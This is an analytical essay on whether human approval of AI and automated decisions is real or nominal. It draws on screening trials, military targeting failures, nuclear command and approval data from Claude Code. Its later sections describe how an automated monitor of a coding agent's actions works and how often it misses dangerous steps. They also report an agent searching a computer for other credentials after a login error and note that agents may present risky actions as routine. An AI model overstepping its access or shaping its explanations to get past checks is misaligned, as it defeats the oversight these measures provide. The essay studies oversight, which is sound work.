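The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast screening. Starting in April 2021, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. For one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is usual. For the other, software rated each mammogram's risk, and one radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk while two read those with high risk. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

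Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's review. They also had 44 percent less reading work, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore also counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The 12 percent difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI group did no worse. Screening detected 80.5 percent of the cancers with AI and 73.8 percent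 without, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

This result is compatible with the less encouraging experiments, since people with AI usually do better than people alone. The trial had no group in which the AI worked by itself, and its main results do not show how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes, so much of the benefit may have come from the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists did. One radiologist plus AI found about 104 percent as many, so the radiologist may have added only a little.

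The division of labour also differed from the usual laboratory task. The software directed radiologists' attention to the images most likely to show cancer, much as in the last row of the table, and they were not asked simply to approve or reject its verdict on each image. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but they could not establish that the division was the cause.

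The radiologists were also experts doing their normal job, and they could examine the image themselves, while the employee in the earlier invented loan example could see only a score. A false alarm in screening leads to more tests, which usually correct it, but a wrong reversal in the loan example is final.

### Which remedies work?

One of the best-supported methods is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's result when reading the images. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when no radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists plus AI did better this way than two radiologists alone. Judging first prevents anchoring during the initial reading, but it saves little work because people must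 still read every image. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also made a first judgement, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show whether judging first helped.

Skitka's report describes a test of simpler remedies on 144 students in the simulated cockpit. Explaining omission and commission errors to the students beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events that the computer failed to announce. The reduction modestly supports the EU AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias.

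Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor adding a second student to the crew made a difference, though the second student also had arithmetic problems to solve.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly improve their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

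More time probably helps people catch mistakes, though nobody has shown how much. In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They may have spent some of the extra time fixing the flaw after finding it.

The evidence for feedback is more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their programs had performed. The share of hidden flaws participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent, while their confidence hardly changed. Every participant got this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

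The evidence on whether planting errors keeps reviewers alert is indirect. In the same study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws in tasks that came right after a failure exposed by the automatic checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If alertness fades that fast, institutions would have to plant errors often. But 11 tasks is a small sample, and overall the participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

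*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends measuring how well oversight works in practice. Planted errors can also help with this. A bank that uses them to test its loan officers should also count how many of the software's correct recommendations the officers overturn. With an estimate of how often the software is wrong, the bank could then calculate whether the officers' review reduces mistakes or adds to them.

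## When has human approval in war become a formality?

Most of the evidence about human approval in war comes from disasters. Investigators and journalists try to establish what the person who gave approval saw, how long they had to decide, whether they could have refused and who took the blame. These cases cannot show how often approval works, because nobody investigates the strikes that people rightly stopped. A bank, by contrast, can plant errors among its loan applications to find out whether its staff notice them.

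### A real decision that was wrong

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but sailors told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was a fighter descending towards them.

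Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the military's investigation, found that Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The mistake probably began when an operator picked up a military code from another aircraft, still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and linked it to the airliner. The crew then seem to have fitted what they saw to what they expected. Fogarty wrote of stress and "unconscious distortion of data". The large screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to compare numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

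Rogers was free to hold his fire, and the captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft harmless. Rogers's approval was therefore a real decision rather than a formality, but he based it on a false report from his own crew that the machine's data would have corrected.

Fogarty recommended no discipline, and the Pentagon partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly near a battle. The Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his service during that period. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

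### Trusting the Patriot

In March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew could not easily check with anyone else because the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived. They had about a minute to decide, and they believed the missile was heading for them.

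The crew could have refused to fire, but the board found that Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered launchers to be ready. The order was not permission to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Although a human was on the loop, nobody meant the last human action before the shot as approval.

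In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the identification equipment performed poorly, that air-defence units did not share enough information, and that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic. Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but by the board's count coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and a crew trained to trust the software would have had no reason to expect those false alarms.

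The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. Neither the board nor the British inquiry treated the crews as the main problem.

### Twenty seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a military system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army adopted its lists after manually checking several hundred names and finding it right about 90 percent of the time. They said officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and one said he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval.

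The Israeli military rejected this account. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the military described Lavender as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The military said such systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and called the reported figures "baseless in fact". It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

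The two sides may disagree less about the software than about how people used it. A database that combines intelligence on individuals could produce a list of suspects, and tired officers may skip the independent checks that an army's rules require. The accounts of six officers who served in the war are substantial evidence that some approvals were perfunctory. They cannot establish what was typical across the force, and the military does not appear to have published records that could show this.

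In December 2024 *The New York Times* supported part of the earlier account, reporting that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack, but said it had followed the law. The report makes hasty approval more plausible but does not confirm the 20-second figure.

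The table compares 20-second and 10-minute reviews over a 12-hour shift without a break. It also shows the staff needed for 1,000 targets, roughly the number the United States reportedly hit on the first day of its 2026 war with Iran, and for the 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly marked.

| Time per approval | Approvals in one shift | Shifts for 1,000 targets | Shifts for 37,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
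| 20 seconds | 2,160 | Less than half of one | 17 |
| 2 minutes | 360 | 3 | 103 |
| 10 minutes | 72 | 14 | 514 |

Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, argues that someone who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. That is right for one officer, who would have 43 seconds for each in a 12-hour day. But 14 officers, a small number for a large military headquarters, could spend 10 minutes on each. A high number of strikes is therefore a reason to check how many officers reviewed them, but it doesn't prove that their approval was a formality.

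### AI and the war in Iran

The American air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI. In a statement that Democracy Now! broadcast, he said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds.

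Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* cites reports of nearly 2,000 targets struck in the first four days of the campaign. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

The role of Anthropic's Claude is known mainly from press reports. Air Force Times describes Claude as ranking targets inside Maven and drafting a legal justification for each strike. If so, a lawyer could receive the proposed target and the argument for its legality from the same software, based on the same records. An error in those records would then affect both.

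On the first morning, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 175, including at least 120 children. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Just Security.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base, and officers at Central Command had worked out the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error.

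An analyst had spotted changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people planning the strike because the computer systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Those warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If CNN's sources are right, this part of the failure looks more like the *Vincennes* than the Patriot, because the computer displayed a useful warning and people did not act on it.

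Whether AI helped cause the strike remains disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people for the error. Bloomberg later reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review named overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats these findings, but its headline goes well beyond them.

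Both accounts could be true. People failed to update the record, and software may then have led from that record to a strike so quickly that nobody ordered a new check. But no public evidence shows that an AI model chose the school, or that slower planners would have caught the mistake.

It is also unclear who approved the strike, what they saw and how long they had. Semafor points out that public satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Without a recent image to compare with the old one, an officer could have spent 10 careful minutes on that file and still approved the strike.

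Central Command has since tried to provide that comparison. With Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it made dozens of changes to the software, which can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Officials stress that Maven does not select targets by itself. It also cannot correct errors in the military's official databases. More AI is a reasonable response to this particular failure, because software is good at comparing thousands of old and new photographs. The changes would be less reassuring if commanders treated the absence of a flag as proof that nobody lives in a building.

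Meanwhile, the Pentagon has fewer people whose job is to raise doubts. It ended its programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Central Command's own team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one by July 2026.

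The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI leaves less time to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists five witnesses, who came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None spoke for the Pentagon, so the hearing was a poor source of information on what had happened at Minab.

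### Who takes the blame?

In a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human can take the blame when a technology fails, protecting the technology and the institution behind it much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts stressed the operators' errors although the control room had given them misleading information.

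If the idea is right, the person closest to the accident should receive much more blame than their control over the system would justify. The military cases do not fit this prediction well. Rogers had a great deal of control and received no punishment. The Patriot crews had much less, but the official reviews concentrated on design, training and missing equipment. In Gaza, no officer who approved a Lavender recommendation is publicly known to have taken the blame for it.

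Nobody has taken the blame for Minab either. President Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran might be responsible. Cooper later testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, a general outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April and the command has held on to it since. In late June, Amnesty International USA complained in *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) that the public was no closer to learning who was responsible. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame. The findings remained unpublished in late September.

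Elish's idea fits better outside combat, as with the captain of the *John S. McCain* and the backup driver of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber. One possible reason for the difference is that armed forces go easy on people who make honest mistakes in combat so that the next crew will not hesitate under attack. That policy is defensible for the crew, but it becomes a problem when nobody higher up answers for the system either, because one of the main reasons for requiring a human decision is to make someone responsible.

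### Signs of nominal approval

The most obvious measure is the refusal rate, but a low rate can mean that the recommendations are good. It should be compared with an independent estimate of how often they are wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, which is the error rate Abraham's sources gave for Lavender. If officers refuse 10, they have approved at least 90 wrong ones. A high refusal rate does not prove good judgement either, because officers may be refusing correct recommendations.

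Average time per decision is useful mainly for showing when a reviewer could not have made a proper assessment. Nobody can assess a house, its occupants and the likely harm to its neighbours in 20 seconds, unless somebody else has already done most of the assessment. Reviewers could easily evade a required minimum time by leaving a file open. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* also notes that even a five-second minimum could put US forces at a disadvantage against an enemy that has none.

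Variation in review times and refusal rates may be more informative than the averages. Officers who are weighing each case should take longer over a crowded apartment block than over a radar in the desert, and should refuse more often when the evidence is old. If every case takes about the same time, or refusals disappear on the busiest days, approval has probably become a formality.

An outsider should also ask these questions:

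- Did the officer see any evidence that did not come through the software? The Cove proposes that a legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on information "independent of the AI". A current photograph would have passed this test at Minab, but a second summary of the same database entry would not.
- What happens to an officer who refuses? If refusing requires a written explanation and approving takes one click, the procedure favours approval.
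- Has anyone tested the officers and the software together, under realistic pressure? Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests say little about how people use AI when they are short of time and under orders.
- Does anyone have the staff to check? The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

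Armed forces will rarely publish such figures during a war, and some of them could help an enemy. They could still share the figures secretly with legislators or inspectors, provided they keep the records. Asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. Without a record of whether AI was used, nobody can work out how carefully an officer checked its advice.

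## Does the nuclear precedent transfer to AI?

The nuclear precedent helps most where decisions are few and easy to recognise. This is true of some military and civilian uses of AI, so people who want human control of AI are partly right when they point to nuclear weapons, as they often do, as evidence that governments can keep it. The precedent is less helpful for an AI agent that works through a thousand small steps an hour, or for an officer who approves hundreds of targets in a shift. The officer's job is very different from that of a president, who will probably never have to decide on a nuclear strike.

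### The case for following the nuclear example

The best argument that the nuclear precedent transfers to AI is that leaders want to keep control out of self-interest. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, and each had reasons to respond faster than the other. Yet if most accounts of Perimeter are right, both left the launch decision to people, even though no treaty or foreign inspector made them do so. Leaders wanted this because they would lose power over missiles that could launch without their permission. They paid for locks, codes and paired crews, and their successors kept these safeguards for decades. Governments and companies also want to stay in charge of their AI, so human control might last there too without anyone forcing it on them.

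Governments can adopt such a rule quickly. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Defense officials found the idea weird, but a version of it appeared in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

In *How Viable is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. Two are encouraging, since shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. The third is discouraging, because Maas expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce from time to time however careful their operators are. He therefore considers assurances of meaningful human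 control largely inadequate. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support his view, since people caught those errors but could not stop the warning system from producing more.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies develop much of it. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it breaks down, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Another common objection is that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which AI lacks. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* answers that governments had to negotiate that line, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved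 disagreement about where it lay.

Much of this debate is about who may have the technology rather than who decides to use it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved them to China on a large scale. A country also either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas the value of AI grows gradually with its performance. These are strong objections to an AI version of the international nuclear inspectorate. They weaken the human-in-the-loop principle less, because it concerns how an owner uses a system it already has. For example, a bank can require a loan officer's decision no matter who else has the same software.

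### Seven conditions

The table compares the conditions that made human decision workable for nuclear weapons with those for three uses of AI.

| Condition | Nuclear launch | Autonomous weapons | Civilian decisions | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | None to launch since 1945 | Up to thousands a day | Often hundreds a day for one reviewer | Possibly a thousand an hour for one agent |
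| Time for each | Minutes after a warning, longer for a first strike | Seconds in missile defence, often longer for planned strikes | Usually hours or days | Seconds, if the work is to continue |
| One recognisable act to approve | Yes, the launch order | Yes for a single shot, less so for a search mission | Usually, such as a refusal or a sentence | Often not, because harm can build up over many steps |
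| State monopoly | Yes | Largely, though cheap drones weaken it | No, but courts and regulators have authority | No |
| Cost of waiting | Low if submarines can still retaliate | High under attack, often low otherwise | Usually low | Small for each act, large in total |
| Irreversibility | Total | Total for anyone killed | Partial, because an appeal can correct much | Usually low, with serious exceptions |
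| Can outsiders check compliance? | No | Hardly | Often, through courts and records | Only if somebody keeps logs and shares them |

State monopoly matters because a government can order its own officers to wait. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts nuclear weapons, which governments tightly control, with AI, where private industry has a much bigger role in deciding what counts as safe. A company that makes its customers approve every step may lose them to one that doesn't. Nuclear commanders never faced this commercial pressure, although they did face rivals with faster missiles.

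The last row supports the nuclear precedent less than people tend to assume. Outsiders can notice a country building up a nuclear arsenal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that reactors, centrifuges and fuel are relatively easy to spot when they cross borders, and that the digital nature of AI models makes similar restraint difficult. But nobody has ever been able to check from outside who, or what, would decide on a launch. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds that the United States and China disclose such different amounts about nuclear command that it is hard to evaluate at which stages human control would apply. AI in civilian decisions meets this condition better than nuclear weapons do, because a court can demand the records, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber.

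### Weapons: one decision, many strikes

Nuclear practice supports less human involvement in autonomous weapons than campaigners might expect. A president who chooses a strike option can release hundreds of warheads with one decision, without approving each one.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, imagines a president approving "option 1A" in a war with China about 30 years from now, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and hit their targets. No such US nuclear weapon exists. McGuire thinks a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects people to delegate later ones, perhaps to AI. Both treat human control mainly as a rule about starting a nuclear war.

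Campaigners who want a person to judge every attack therefore need other arguments, such as Asaro's. But defenders of autonomous weapons can't fully rely on the precedent either. A nuclear option has fixed targets, whereas a drone sent to search for tanks chooses its targets after the commander approves the mission. The closest equivalent to nuclear practice would be for a commander to approve a list of identified targets, with enough time to read it.

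That could work for planned strikes, where waiting an hour often does little harm, but not for a ship under missile attack. The risk of waiting can also change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race could accelerate the automation of warfare and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, which might lead governments to delegate even nuclear launches to AI. Submarines made it safer for a president to wait. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that AI could help an enemy find them, which would weaken the precedent even for nuclear command.

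### Civilian decisions: the reason transfers, the procedure doesn't

A wrong decision about a loan or a benefit can usually be corrected, so a person need not always approve it beforehand. A fast and honest appeal can provide much of the same protection. But sometimes the harm occurs before an appeal can be heard, as when Michigan took money from people's wages over false findings of fraud. Such decisions are closer to a nuclear launch because a later correction comes too late to prevent the harm, so the case for requiring human approval first is stronger.

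The argument from authority transfers to some civilian decisions, such as a judge's sentence, but not to others, such as a loan officer's, because a loan officer has no public mandate. If software predicted repayment better than the officer and treated applicants fairly, applicants would lose little by having it decide, provided they could appeal to a person when the data were wrong.

### A thousand actions an hour

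Requiring a person to approve each action is most clearly impractical with AI agents. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person spends 10 seconds on each, every hour of the agent's work needs about 2 hours and 47 minutes of review. A company with 100 such agents would need about 278 reviewers working without a break.

Nuclear command employs many people to prepare for a decision that may never come, while one person overseeing AI agents faces a constant stream of mostly trivial decisions.

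The best public figures on how people respond to approval requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the figure was 97 percent and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

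People also review fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article about an earlier Anthropic study, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. These users have moved from in the loop to on the loop, and some may be supervising better than they did when they approved each action.

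Careful reviewers could approve 97 percent of requests, since most commands are harmless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

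Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point.

These results come from Anthropic, which wants people to use the product it tested. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Programmers protecting their own code would probably do better. Each session included one dangerous command, and the article does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Still, the decline over a session fits what psychologists have found about repetition, and it is hard to see why Anthropic's interests would produce that pattern.

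In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. The check lets most actions through and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking a person.

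The check makes mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the check missed 17 percent. It also blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. Suppose an agent takes 20,000 actions in a 20-hour week and 20 of them are dangerous. At those rates, the check would let three or four dangerous actions through and wrongly block about 80 harmless ones. A person who caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous actions would let about 17 through. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems, which makes sense if there are few enough to review each one carefully.

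Another reason not to rely on the automated check alone is that the same company built the agent and the model that reviews it, so the two could share a blind spot.

### An agent that explains itself

An AI agent often writes the explanation that a person reads before approving its next step. It can describe a risky action as routine, even without intending to deceive anyone, if it is wrong about what the action will do. A warhead does not shape the advice its operator receives. Nuclear warning computers have misled people, but the faulty circuit of June 1980 would have sent the same false numbers no matter who was watching.

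Anthropic's engineers hid the agent's explanations from the automated check because they thought those explanations might lead it to classify a dangerous step as safe. The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. A test version that also received the agent's messages and the results of its actions was worse at catching overeager behaviour. A human user normally sees all of that text, and in this respect is less protected than the automated check.

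*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help people oversee frontier models are weakening. An oversight procedure that works with this year's agents might therefore fail with next year's, even if nobody changes it. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, changed slowly enough for crews to spend careers learning how one kind of missile behaved.

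Nuclear practice offers a partial remedy in its rule that a second kind of sensor should confirm an attack. Whoever approves an AI agent's actions could likewise get evidence that the agent did not write, such as the exact command, a list of the files it would delete and a note of whether copies exist. Claude Code's automated check already receives something like this before a command that could discard unsaved work. A person would need a version they could read in a few seconds, which is harder to provide.

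### What if the machine decides better?

No computer has been shown to judge better than the president whether to start a nuclear war, so the nuclear powers have not had to choose between the person with legitimate authority to decide and a machine that judges more accurately. AI may make that choice necessary, and the leaders of several AI companies argued about it in public in November 2026.

In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) described a view that had become common among some Anthropic employees, that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The sources were people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning,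 they hold that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person.

The report also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

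Executives at other companies objected to handing control over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept such a handover. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Axios that it was extraordinarily common for people concerned with AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcomed it.

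Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He argued that government should remain subject to democratic processes even if an autocrat could make decisions more efficiently. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report.

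Amodei, Altman and Wang are closer in their public positions than the argument makes them appear. All three reject handing society over to AI, and all three work for companies that are automating more and more human work. They have not agreed on when automating a task becomes handing over governance.

The self-driving argument works for cars because they make huge numbers of trips, the results come in quickly, and nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad. Researchers can therefore establish whether a human or a machine drives more safely. Nuclear retaliation has none of these features. Nobody could collect enough cases to show that a machine decides better, and people would disagree about what "better" meant. Sentencing lies in between, because researchers can count how many offenders commit new crimes but can't measure how much punishment an offender deserves.

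Amodei's distinction also fits the different reasons for having a person decide. If the person is there only to catch errors, a sufficiently good machine could make them unnecessary, but accuracy alone can't replace a mandate from voters or a constitution.

The distinction is weak because tasks add up. A ministry could let AI draft its rules, rank its cases and summarise the results for the minister. Each of these would be a task, and the minister would still sign everything. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar fear that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Humans would then have only nominal control of society, even though no one had decided to hand control over.

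Amodei names building the next generation of AI as one task that needs limits. He thinks if AI does this with too little supervision, its capabilities could grow faster than people can control them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said Claude already wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September. Supervising that much code poses the same problem of volume as approving an agent's actions, so a promise of meaningful supervision needs to specify what people actually look at.

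### Plans, reserved decisions and audits

One alternative is for a person to approve a plan and its limits, then let the agent carry it out. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but some of those rejections must be about taste or design rather than safety, so people aren't necessarily catching 13 times as many dangers. If an agent presented two plans an hour and a person spent five minutes on each, review would take 10 minutes an hour instead of 167.

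It can be hard to tell what a plan permits. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own computer. When the automated check misses a dangerous action, it has usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A person who approves a plan can also agree to more than they realise. A useful plan therefore has to state its limits, such as which files the agent may change, how much it may spend and what information may leave the organisation. It also has to state when the agent must stop and ask.

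Another option is to reserve a short list of decisions for people. This is the closest to nuclear practice, which reserves the launch order for the president. Anthropic's tool has a small version of this. Its automated check should never approve sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do so must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. If five of an agent's 1,000 hourly actions were on the list and each took two minutes to review, one person doing nothing else could oversee six agents.

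A reserved list works only if the agent cannot get around it. Some researchers have proposed "permissive action links for AI", named after the coded locks on nuclear weapons. But one of Anthropic's agents hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. A coded lock would have done little to stop it if the code had been stored on that computer. Sharing such locks could also be difficult. Hatz discusses a study by Ding of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with rivals. The study found that sharing complex technology required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. Rival AI developers would face the same difficulty.

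The list also has to name acts that somebody can recognise. "Launch a nuclear weapon" and "transfer more than 10,000 euros" are easy to recognise, but "do something that leads to a serious data leak" is not, because the leak may come from several steps that each look harmless.

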